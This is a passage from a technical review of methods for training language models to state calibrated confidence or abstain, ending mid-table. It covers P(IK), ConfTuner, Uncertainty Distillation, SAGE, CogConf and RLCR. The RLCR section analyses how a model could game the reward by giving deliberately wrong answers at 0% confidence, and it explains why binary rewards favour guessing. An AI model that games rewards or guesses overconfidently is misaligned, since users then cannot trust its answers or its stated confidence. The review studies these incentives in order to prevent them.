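per answer. The bound is highest when c equals τ, where it is ½√V. The "sure" answers in the example have c = 0.8 and V = 0.0225, so the most a user can lose at τ = 0.8 is 0.075 per "sure" answer. The example reaches this limit, since 0.075 on half of the questions is 0.0375 overall. For "sure" answers, the loss disappears when τ is below 0.65 or above 0.95, because then the user would treat both types the same way even with full information. The loss from the whole tag, averaged evenly over all thresholds from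 0 to 1, is half of the grouping loss.

The same paper tested which measures predict the benefit of finer confidence, using classifiers that detect hate speech rather than models that answer questions. Across six pre-trained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds, it measured this benefit as the improvement in decisions from further training, beyond the improvement from recalibration. An estimate of how much grouping loss worsens decisions explained about half of the variation in this benefit (r² ≈ 0.5), whereas calibration error, Brier score and AUROC each explained at most a tenth. Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence is fine-grained enough for its users.

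### Noise in the tags

The labels so far are based on the model's true accuracy on each type of question, but developers have to estimate that accuracy. R-Tuning tags each training question according to a single answer, so a type that the model answers correctly 65% of the time gets the tag "unknown" on 35% of its questions. Across the four types, one tag in five differs from the tag that applying a cutoff of 0.5 to the true probability would give.

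Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise, but it also changes what a model can learn from the tags. The table gives the percentage of questions of each type tagged "known" under four rules, assuming repeated answers to a question are independent.

| A question is "known" if | 95% type | 65% type | 35% type | 5% type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its one answer is right | 95 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
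| at least six of ten answers are right | 100 | 75 | 9 | 0 |
| more than half of 100 answers are right | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| all ten answers are right | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Tagging each question from a single answer, as in the top row, is the noisiest rule, but it is the only one whose percentages match the true probabilities. With enough questions of each type, the noise averages out, and a model trained on these tags learns to give "known" a probability of 65% on the second type.

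Tagging each question by the majority of 100 answers gives much cleaner tags, but it marks practically every question of both easier types "known". These tags don't distinguish the two types, so collecting more of them can't help. Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, which tags a question "known" only if all ten answers are correct. Under this rule, 99% of the questions in the type that the model answers correctly 65% of the time are tagged "unknown", and training on more data would only make a model more certain of this tag.

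The form of the output matters too. Suppose the developer uses single-answer tags but has the model write whichever word is likelier. If the model follows the majority of the tags it has seen, the noise averages out as the dataset grows, and its chance of learning the wrong word for the 65% type falls from about 24% with five training questions to 6% with 25 and less than 0.1% with 100. But once it has learned the right word, it writes "known" for both easier types, so the grouping loss stays at 0.0225 however large the dataset is.

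The additional data must also include new questions, because training repeatedly on the same ones lets the model memorize each tag, including those that came from a lucky or unlucky answer. More samples per question don't always help. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, all four rules tag that question "unknown". When the model answers every question this consistently, each rule produces the percentages in the top row, and measuring the model's accuracy on that type of question requires more questions of the same type.

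### The reason for the uncertainty

A model may have a 20% chance of being right because it lacks the knowledge or because the question is incomplete. Neither "I don't know" nor "20%" shows which. The difference matters because a search may supply missing knowledge, but only the user can complete the question.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, built a benchmark called UA-Bench to test whether models can tell the difference. It has more than 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. Data uncertainty, in their terms, means that a question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information. Model uncertainty means that the question has a definite answer which is beyond the model. (Data uncertainty is not the irreducible noise in the Brier score, much of which comes from questions with definite answers.)

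The model reasons step by step, then either answers or gives one of two refusals, "data uncertain" or "model uncertain". "Data uncertain" is the right response to questions with no objective answer and to math problems with a condition removed. The remaining questions are answerable but hard, such as olympiad problems and questions that would normally require a web search. "Model uncertain" is the right response to those the model fails to answer, so the correct labels differ between models.

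Each kind of uncertainty has its own F1 score, computed on the unanswerable questions and the answerable ones that the model failed. A model that refused every question, choosing between the two refusals by coin flip, would score 50 on both. One that always output "data uncertain" would score 67 for data uncertainty and 0 for model uncertainty. The table shows five of the 18 models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

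| Model | Knowledge: data | Knowledge: model | Reasoning: data | Reasoning: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at recognizing data uncertainty and much worse at recognizing model uncertainty. The first conclusion seems generous, because 14 of the 18 scores for data uncertainty on knowledge questions were between 66.9 and 78.2, not far above what a model would get by always attributing its uncertainty to the question.

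More accurate models weren't reliably better at explaining their failures. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on both reasoning and knowledge tasks, but its explanation scores were lower than those of GPT-4o, which answered far fewer questions correctly. The benchmark also includes five pairs of Qwen3 models with and without a "thinking" mode. Thinking lowered the average of the two explanation scores on reasoning tasks in all five pairs, but raised it on knowledge tasks in four.

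The most extreme case is the largest Qwen3 model, whose score for model uncertainty on reasoning tasks was 84.8 without thinking and 0.0 with it. The thinking version got a fifth of the olympiad problems wrong, but none of its responses described a problem as beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning biases a model toward treating every problem as solvable, so it attributes its failures to the question. That may be right, but a model that gave a wrong answer every time would also score zero.

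In other cases, models wrongly attributed their failure to the question. The question of which joke was removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008 is well defined, but models that couldn't answer it often called it vague. Models made the opposite mistake on a problem about two chocolate makers that doesn't give either one's hourly output. They introduced symbols for the missing quantities and then attributed the failure to their own limits.

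Asking models to give a reason for refusing doesn't seem to make them refuse more. On questions that normally need a web search, GPT-5 mini and a small Qwen3 model refused about as often when "I don't know" was the only refusal available as when they had to choose between two refusals that gave different reasons.

Training can also improve the choice. Ren and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on 5,000 math problems, some of which they rewrote to be too hard or to lack a condition. On reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B's score for model uncertainty rose from 18.7 to 60.8 with no loss of accuracy. On knowledge questions, which the training didn't include, it rose from 35.6 to 54.1. A 4-billion-parameter model improved less on knowledge questions, from 7.6 to 20.7.

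### The case for coarse labels

Coarse labels require fewer answers than precise accuracy estimates. For the question type with 65% accuracy, a developer needs about 90 answers to estimate that accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points, but with 25 answers can correctly tell whether it is above 50% in 94% of cases. For the type with 95% accuracy, five answers are almost always enough to tell.

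Coarse labels are also robust to small errors in the estimates. If the estimate for the easiest type is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the tag doesn't change. Errors mostly flip tags near the cutoff, where a wrong tag makes little difference to a user whose threshold is the same as the cutoff. The same is true of the borderline questions that CRaFT and GeoDe drop.

Finer labels are useful only if there is enough data to estimate them. Kull and Flach point out that calibration is simple when a model has only a few possible outputs, each with many examples. Perez-Lebel and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that dividing the questions too finely leaves too few examples in each group.

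For the four types, estimating each type's accuracy from n answers adds 0.1375/n to the expected Brier score. Pooling the two easier types as "sure" and the two harder ones as "unsure" halves this to about 0.069/n but adds the grouping loss of 0.0225. With three answers per type, both approaches give an expected score of about 0.183. The sure/unsure labels do better with fewer answers, and the per-type labels do better with more. This comparison assumes that the developer already knows which types to pool, but it suggests that targets based on three answers, like many of those in APRICOT, are close to the point where finer labels stop improving the score.

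Coarse labels are easy to read, since "sure" requires no arithmetic. But readers need to know how often "sure" answers are right, and they can't learn that from the word alone.

A few more levels recover most of the information a binary label loses. The five-word scale that Lin and colleagues tested has intervals of 20 percentage points, so each of the four types would get its own word. The midpoint of each type's interval differs by 0.05 from that type's probability of being right, which gives a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.1375 for exact confidence and 0.16 for the binary tag. A user at τ = 0.8 would accept the same answers as with exact confidence. Such a scale doesn't have to distort training either. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that, with suitably designed rewards, a model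 limited to a fixed list of confidence values does best by stating the nearest one above or below its true probability of being right.

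## How are models trained to state finer-grained confidence?

Developers can train a model to state graded confidence without sorting questions into groups. One approach trains on single answers marked right or wrong, using a loss that is lowest when the model reports its true chance of being right. The other samples many answers to each question and uses them to compute a separate confidence target for each question. Neither relies on the assumption behind cluster-accuracy targets that the questions in a group are equally hard.

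### Graded confidence from right-or-wrong outcomes

Suppose a model has probability q of being right on a set of questions it cannot tell apart, and gives all of them the confidence s. With squared error, the average loss is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), as in the previous section, so it is lowest at s = q. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, is −ln s for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. Its average is

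L(s) = −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s),

and its slope is

L′(s) = (s − q) / [s(1 − s)].

The slope is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above q, so this loss is also lowest at s = q. The best prediction can therefore be any number between 0 and 1, even though every label is either 0 or 1.

This depends on the loss. With absolute error, the average is q + (1 − 2q)s, which is a straight line in s, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1. Here are the three losses for q = 0.7:

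| Stated confidence | Squared error | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

Squared error and cross-entropy have the same optimal confidence, but cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a loss of 0.98 under squared error, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under cross-entropy, which has no maximum.

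The derivation assumes that the model hasn't memorized the outcomes, but a model can memorize them if it trains on a small set for long enough. The derivation also holds only for questions like those in training, since q may be different on other questions.

### Predicting "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues trained a model with cross-entropy to predict P(IK), the probability that it will answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training set. The total loss on these copies is 30 times the loss on a single example with a target of 2/3, so the binary labels together act as a fractional target.

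They added a small output layer to the model to produce the probability, and fine-tuned both together. They also tried having the model write its confidence in steps of 10%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and dropped the idea.

The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. The table shows its results on other tasks after training on TriviaQA alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Each cell gives the AUROC, which here measures how well the model separates questions it usually gets right from the rest, followed by the Brier score.

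| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that ranking can transfer when calibration doesn't. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was very good at separating the arithmetic problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, but its Brier score was more than four times its score after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score was much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. The trivia-trained model was generally underconfident on new tasks.

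GSM8K was new to the model in both columns. Training on more tasks improved both scores, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the Brier scores in this row are somewhat misleading, because the model fails most GSM8K problems and can score well by giving nearly all of them a low P(IK).

P(IK) could just measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, researchers trained it on two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data and compared their scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. On questions only model A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.46 for A and 0.41 for B. On questions only B got right, it was 0.41 for A and 0.48 for B. P(IK) is therefore partly specific to the model, but the effect is small, at about 6 percentage points.

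P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013. When the researchers put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although training had included no such documents.

### ConfTuner

P(IK) comes from an added output layer, so users see it only if a developer displays it. *ConfTuner* applies a proper scoring rule to confidence that the model writes out. The difficulty is that a written "80" is a token and not a number that training can nudge up or down. The method works around this by using the probabilities of all the numbers the model might have written:

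1. Have the model answer a question and begin to state its confidence.
2. Read off the probability of each possible confidence token, from 0 to N, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Mark the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0).
4. Fine-tune the model to reduce the tokenized Brier score,

loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/N)²,

where wᵢ is the probability of the token i. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its stated confidence from these probabilities.

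Suppose a model that uses a scale from 0 to 100 has just given an answer, and its next token is "90" with probability 0.6, "70" with probability 0.3 and "20" with probability 0.1. If the answer is wrong, the loss is

0.6 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.637.

If it is right, the loss is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.097.

A wrong answer moves probability from "90" toward "20", and a right answer moves it the other way. If 70% of such answers are right, the average loss is 0.259. Putting all the probability on "70" would reduce the loss to 0.21, the lowest possible.

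More generally, if the possible confidence values have mean m and variance v under the model's probabilities, the average loss is

(m − q)² + v + q(1 − q).

Without the variance term, a model that wrote "100" seven times in ten and "0" the other three would do as well as one that always wrote "70", although no reader could use the first model's confidence. The paper proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest to q.

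#### Results on old and new datasets

The training set was 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each. These questions usually require several steps of reasoning. The paper tested the models on new HotpotQA questions and on four unseen datasets: GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA (questions with implicit reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA (questions that commonly mislead people). The table gives values before and after training, and the averages cover only the unseen datasets.

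| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unseen average | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, unseen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

Qwen's calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after training on the same kind of question. The proof describes the lowest point of the loss, and training can end far from it.

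Llama's confidence partly followed the difficulty of the new questions. After training, it answered 33% of HotpotQA questions and 72% of TriviaQA questions correctly. A model that always gave 33% as its confidence would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39 on TriviaQA, whereas Llama's was 0.04. On TruthfulQA, where Llama answered 37% of questions correctly, its ECE was 0.20, worse than the 0.04 that a constant 33% would have had.

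Calibration also depends on the training questions. Training on GSM8K instead raised Llama's ECE from 0.04 to 0.10 on TriviaQA and from 0.04 to 0.23 on HotpotQA, but lowered it from 0.14 to 0.11 on StrategyQA.

Training the models to state their confidence also changed their accuracy, mostly for the worse. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA and from 71% to 67% on StrategyQA. Ministral's accuracy fell by almost 6 points on StrategyQA but rose by 5 on TruthfulQA.

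#### What the training has to change

Even a thousand graded answers can be enough to fine-tune a confidence estimate that beats baseline methods and generalizes well. For this to work, training has to change the model's internal features, and not just fit a classifier to the features it already has. The ablations in *ConfTuner* point the same way, though the difference there is modest. Averaged over all five datasets, training Llama itself gave an AUROC of 0.67 and an ECE of 0.11, while training only a new linear layer on top gave 0.66 and 0.13. (The layer started from the model's own output weights. With random starting weights, its ECE was 0.20.)

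The model also uses its answer when stating confidence. When the prompt asked for confidence before the answer, average AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.64 and ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.18.

Such a model can also judge answers that it didn't write. Llama, trained on HotpotQA, assigned a confidence to each of GPT-4o's answers. Averaged over the five datasets, these confidences had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidences. This fits the small model-specific effect that Kadavath and colleagues found. Much of what a model learns about its own errors seems to apply to other models too, presumably because the same questions are hard for them.

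### Uncertainty Distillation

Sampling-based methods start from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. *Uncertainty Distillation* measures this variation, corrects it using an answer key, and trains the model to put the result into words:

1. Sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and merge answers that differ only in punctuation or capitalization.
2. Calculate each answer's frequency, meaning its share of the 100 samples.
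3. Compare the frequencies with the answer key to find out how often answers of a given frequency are right. Isotonic regression then fits a function from frequency to accuracy that never decreases.
4. Sort the corrected values into five bins of equal width, named from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
5. Add the bin's name to the answer and fine-tune the model on the result. The training set includes at most one wrong answer per question.

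Suppose 80 of 100 sampled answers are option B and 20 are option C. If answers that appear in 80% of samples are right 65% of the time, B gets the label "high confidence" (60% to 80%). If answers that appear in 20% of samples are right 10% of the time, C gets "very low confidence". After training, the model states its confidence along with a single answer, so users don't have to wait for 100 samples.

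The table compares the AUROC with that of two alternatives on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Semantic clustering samples 20 answers to each test question and groups them by meaning.

| Model and test set | Prompting | Semantic clustering | Uncertainty Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 |
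| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 |

The trained model did best every time, and it needed only one answer per question, while clustering needed 20. The paper describes the loss in accuracy as small, but Llama got 53% of the MMLU questions right after training, compared with 61% when prompted for an answer and a confidence. In the other three cases, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points.

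Training a smaller model on three wrong answers per question instead of none increased AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%.

The paper doesn't report ECE, since a phrase like "high confidence" has no single numerical value. It plots the accuracy of each bin instead, and accuracy generally rises with stated confidence. It leaves questions on new subjects to future work. Step 3 could work less well on a new subject, because the fitted function describes how often frequent answers are right on the calibration questions, and frequent answers may be less reliable elsewhere.

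### SAGE

In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) compute a target from repeated answers without checking whether any of them are right. Their "group-level" target uses a group of 20 answers to one question, whereas Lin and colleagues and APRICOT use groups of different questions.

Their target is an uncertainty between 0 and 1, where high values mean low confidence. They wanted it to be fine-grained and also to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but these goals conflict. Counting final answers ignores the rest of each response, so two sets of responses with the same majority share get the same target. Comparing the responses' embeddings gives a smoother measure, but it can treat "52" and "53" as nearly the same answer when only one is correct.

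SAGE therefore multiplies two similarities for each pair of responses. One compares their embeddings, and is 1 if these are identical. The other is 1 if the final answers match and c if they don't, with c set to 0.8 in the main experiments. The products form a matrix. Dividing it by the number of responses, K, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and the target is the normalized entropy of these eigenvalues:

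t = −Σ λ ln λ / ln K.

For two responses with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The value of t rises from 0 when the responses are identical (k = 1) to 1 when they have nothing in common (k = 0). Two responses with the same embedding but different final answers have k = 0.8 and t = 0.47.

The paper's formula and its reported results don't seem to match. Under the formula, a higher c makes differing answers count as more similar, which can only lower the target t or leave it unchanged. But for the math problems in MATH-500, the paper reports that the average target rose from 0.19 at c = 0 to 0.47 at c = 1. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to find out which is right.

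For training, the model writes an uncertainty after each of several answers to the same question. Shi and colleagues give more weight to the uncertainties closest to t and train the model to produce them. They apply the loss only to the words that express uncertainty, so that training doesn't directly reward any particular answer.

#### What the SAGE scores measure

In the main results, ECE on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 0.55 with prompting to 0.02. However, the scores appear to compare the model's stated uncertainty with the target t, not with whether its answers were right.

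The paper's experiment with c = 0 shows this, because the trained model expressed no uncertainty about any answer. The reported accuracies suggest that it was right somewhat more than half the time, so its Brier score against the outcomes should be around 0.4. The paper reports 0.08, which is roughly the score from comparing an uncertainty of zero with the targets. The low ECE therefore shows that the model learned to predict how much its own answers vary, which is an achievement but not the same as calibration.

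Another measure, the accuracy of the model's most confident answers, does use correctness. Compared with prompting, accuracy in what appears to be the most confident half of the answers rose from 33% to 57% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), from 44% to 65% on TriviaQA, and from 66% to 74% on MATH-500. A supervised baseline also reached 74% on MATH-500.

### When a model repeats the same error

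The main objection to agreement-based targets is that they miss consistent errors. If a model answers "Sydney" all 20 times it is asked for Australia's capital, SAGE's target uncertainty is close to zero, and training teaches the model to sound sure of that answer. Shi and colleagues concede that a model may be stable but wrong, and describe their method as a complement to training on correctness.

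The correction step in *Uncertainty Distillation* corrects confidence only on average. If answers that appear in all 100 samples are right 85% of the time, the step assigns a confidence of 0.85 to every such answer, including the wrong answer "Sydney". Training on whether each answer is correct can teach the model to be less confident on questions like that one, if its internal representation distinguishes them from the others.

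Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, also start from repeated errors, but they object to using the share of correct samples as the training target because it ignores how the wrong answers are distributed. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and a model that gives ten different wrong answers both score zero, although the first seems confident and the second seems to be guessing.

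Their target, CogConf, adjusts the share of correct samples, A, by the entropy H of the wrong answers. With N samples, of which a share r are refusals, it is

- 0.25 × (1 − r) × (1 − H / ln N) if no sample is correct;
- A + 0.25 × (1 − A) × H / ln N if at least one is correct, with refusals counted as one more kind of wrong answer.

Here are four cases with ten samples, where the correct answer is "Paris":

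| Sampled answers | Share correct | CogConf |
|---|---|---|
| ten "Lyon" | 0 | 0.25 |
| ten different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| four "Paris", six "Lyon" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| four "Paris", six different wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.52 |

If the model's final answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability, it will probably answer "Lyon" in the third row and "Paris" in the fourth, so the fourth deserves more confidence.

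The targets in the first two rows are harder to defend to someone deciding whether to rely on the answer. "Lyon" is wrong all ten times, but its target is higher than that of the scattered guesses. Li and colleagues want stated confidence to reflect what the model believes, and by that standard the higher target is correct. But the user needs to know the chance that the answer is right, which is zero in both cases. CogConf thus moves back toward measuring agreement when the model repeats a wrong answer, which is when agreement is misleading, although the cap of 0.25 limits how much confidence the model is trained to state.

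#### Results with CogConf

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, rewarding the models for stating a confidence close to a target value. They tested the models on four other datasets: ScienceQA, SportQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge. The table gives average ECE and AUROC, in that order, for training with CogConf as the target and for the same training with the share of correct samples as the target.

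| Model and test sets | Prompting | Share correct | CogConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, training datasets | 0.265 / 0.594 | 0.102 / 0.614 | 0.075 / 0.642 |
| Llama-3-8B, unseen datasets | 0.275 / 0.559 | 0.089 / 0.642 | 0.066 / 0.654 |
| Mistral-7B, training datasets | 0.273 / 0.610 | 0.148 / 0.702 | 0.078 / 0.727 |
| Mistral-7B, unseen datasets | 0.234 / 0.571 | 0.106 / 0.667 | 0.061 / 0.692 |

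Training on sampled answers accounts for most of the improvement in calibration, and CogConf adds a smaller gain. On the unseen datasets, about three quarters of that smaller gain in ECE comes from SportQA. The Llama model trained on the share of correct samples was also 8 percentage points less accurate on SportQA than the one trained on CogConf. In an overconfident model, lower accuracy would by itself widen the gap between confidence and accuracy.

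In another experiment, the CogConf model's average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 9.1 for questions that the model always answered correctly and 5.4 for questions on which it gave scattered wrong answers. This gap of 3.7 was three times the gap with the share of correct samples. But the experiment left out questions on which the model repeats one wrong answer, so the paper gives no direct evidence about the case that motivates the objection. A confidence of 5.4 is also very high for questions the model never got right.

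The reward may contribute to this kind of overconfidence. It depends on the absolute distance between the stated confidence and the target, so on questions that the model can't tell apart, it gets the highest average reward by stating the median target rather than the mean. If six of ten such questions have a target of 1 and four have a target of 0, the reward is highest when the model states 100% confidence, even though it is right on only 60% of them. With a squared distance, the reward would be highest at 60%.

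### What each kind of label costs

The methods differ most in how many answers the developer has to generate and in whether someone has to know the correct ones.

| Method | Answers per training question | Answers in total | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK) | 30 | 30 per question | needed to grade every sample |
| ConfTuner | 1 | 2,000 | needed to grade each answer |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 100 | 2 million per dataset | needed to correct the frequencies |
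| SAGE | 20 | 8,000 to 64,000 per dataset | not needed for the target |
| CogConf | 10 | 10 per question | needed to grade every sample |

Grading 100 short answers to a question takes little more work than grading one, because a program can compare them all with the same reference answer. Long answers need a human or another model to judge them, so training on single outcomes saves a lot of work. Sampling-based methods also need a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This rule is easy to write for multiple-choice letters but hard for open-ended text, where Shi and colleagues warn that their rules may add noise.

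If the total number of answers is fixed, it is better to spend them on new questions than on repeats. Suppose the model can't tell a set of questions apart, but its chance p of answering correctly varies from one to the next. A developer who generates B answers, m for each question, can estimate the average accuracy with a variance of

[m · Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]] / B,

which is lowest at m = 1. If p is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.5 for the other half, 2,000 answers to 2,000 different questions give a standard error of 1 percentage point. Spending the same 2,000 answers on 20 questions, 100 for each, gives a standard error of 4.6 points.

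Repeated answers are therefore most useful when questions with known answers are scarce but computing power is plentiful. They also give each question a fairly accurate target, which reduces the risk that the model memorizes a lucky guess.

Direct comparisons of the two approaches have given opposite results. *ConfTuner* compares its method with SaySelf, which bases its targets on the consistency of 100 sampled responses and used 9 million responses in all. On the four unseen datasets, Llama's average ECE was 0.13 with ConfTuner and 0.23 with SaySelf. Li and colleagues compared CogConf with a method that rewards the model for each single outcome using a logarithmic scoring rule. On their unseen datasets, average ECE was about 0.06 with CogConf and 0.10 with the outcome reward, for both models. In each case the paper's own method did better, and the competing methods differed in their losses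 and training procedures as well as in their labels.

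## How do rewards in reinforcement learning shape abstention and confidence?

Reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more likely, so whether a model learns to say "I don't know" depends on the reward for saying it. Developers of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. As Kalai and colleagues point out, this gives guessing a higher expected reward than abstaining, just as ordinary accuracy scoring does.

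Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, applies this incentive by comparing several responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that one of eight responses is correct, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125, so the correct answer ends up at +0.875 and each of the others at −0.125, which means that training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer.

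This reward also ignores confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, which raised accuracy from 40% to 63%. The trained model almost always reported confidence close to 100%. Its ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a constant confidence of 100% would get at 63% accuracy. Training had lowered ECE from 0.53, but only because the model got more questions right. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

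### Giving "I don't know" its own reward

The obvious repair is a reward with three values. If a correct answer earns C, a wrong answer earns W and an abstention earns A, then answering pays when the chance of being right is greater than

(A − W) / (C − W).

The earlier scoring rule gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which sets the threshold at τ. For the eight responses above and τ = 0.75, the correct answer ends up at +0.69, the abstentions at +0.44 and the wrong answers at −0.31. Training now encourages the model to abstain on this question, but it still encourages the correct answer more.

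TruthRL (2025) trains models with a three-valued reward. According to Terven and colleagues, its main experiments keep the three values fixed and use a language model to judge whether answers are correct. Damani and colleagues place it in a family of methods that give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.5, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its chance of being correct is above 0.5. A model trained this way, like one that tags its answers as sure or unsure, suits only users with one particular tolerance for error.

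Reinforcement learning can destroy information about how likely a model is to be right, even when supervised training on the same coarse labels would keep it. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right but can't tell which ones. Supervised training on "sure" and "unsure" tags teaches it to give "sure" a probability of 0.7. If the model is instead rewarded with 1 when its tag matches the outcome and 0 otherwise, saying "sure" with probability x earns 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 1. The best policy is therefore to say "sure" every time, so the probability of "sure" no longer reflects the 30% chance of error.

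Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make a similar argument about confidence read from token probabilities. They say that reinforcement learning keeps moving probability toward responses with even a slight advantage, whereas supervised training matches the frequencies in the data. In the open models they tested, confidence fell toward zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one when accuracy passed a certain level. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. The fine-tuning data covered all seven test tasks, so this doesn't show that these gains carry over to new tasks.

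Written confidence avoids the problem. A model can be completely certain to write "70%" and still tell the reader that it has doubts.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues reward written confidence directly. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer and a confidence s, and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness:

- a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − s)²;
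- a wrong answer earns −s².

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, they earn 0.51 and lose 0.09.

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong, since it could then report a confidence of 0% and be perfectly calibrated. The reward rules this out. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score is lowest when the model reports s = p, and is then p(1 − p). The expected reward for an honest report is therefore

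p − p(1 − p) = p².

The average reward increases with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best to give the most likely answer and report its true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then receives 0.36 on average and one with a 50% chance receives 0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence receives 0.

The guarantee holds only when the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that states 100% confidence on questions it gets right 40% of the time averages a reward of -0.2 per question. It would do better by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which scores 0. Keeping its answers and lowering its confidence to 40% would do better still, averaging +0.16, but the model has to learn to do this during training.

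#### Results on HotpotQA and six other datasets

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one, and a third had neither. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence score. The test questions had both needed paragraphs, so they were easier than the training mix.

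The table compares RLCR with three other kinds of training. The separate classifier is a second model of the same size that reads the first model's reasoning and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. The last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | New datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
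| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
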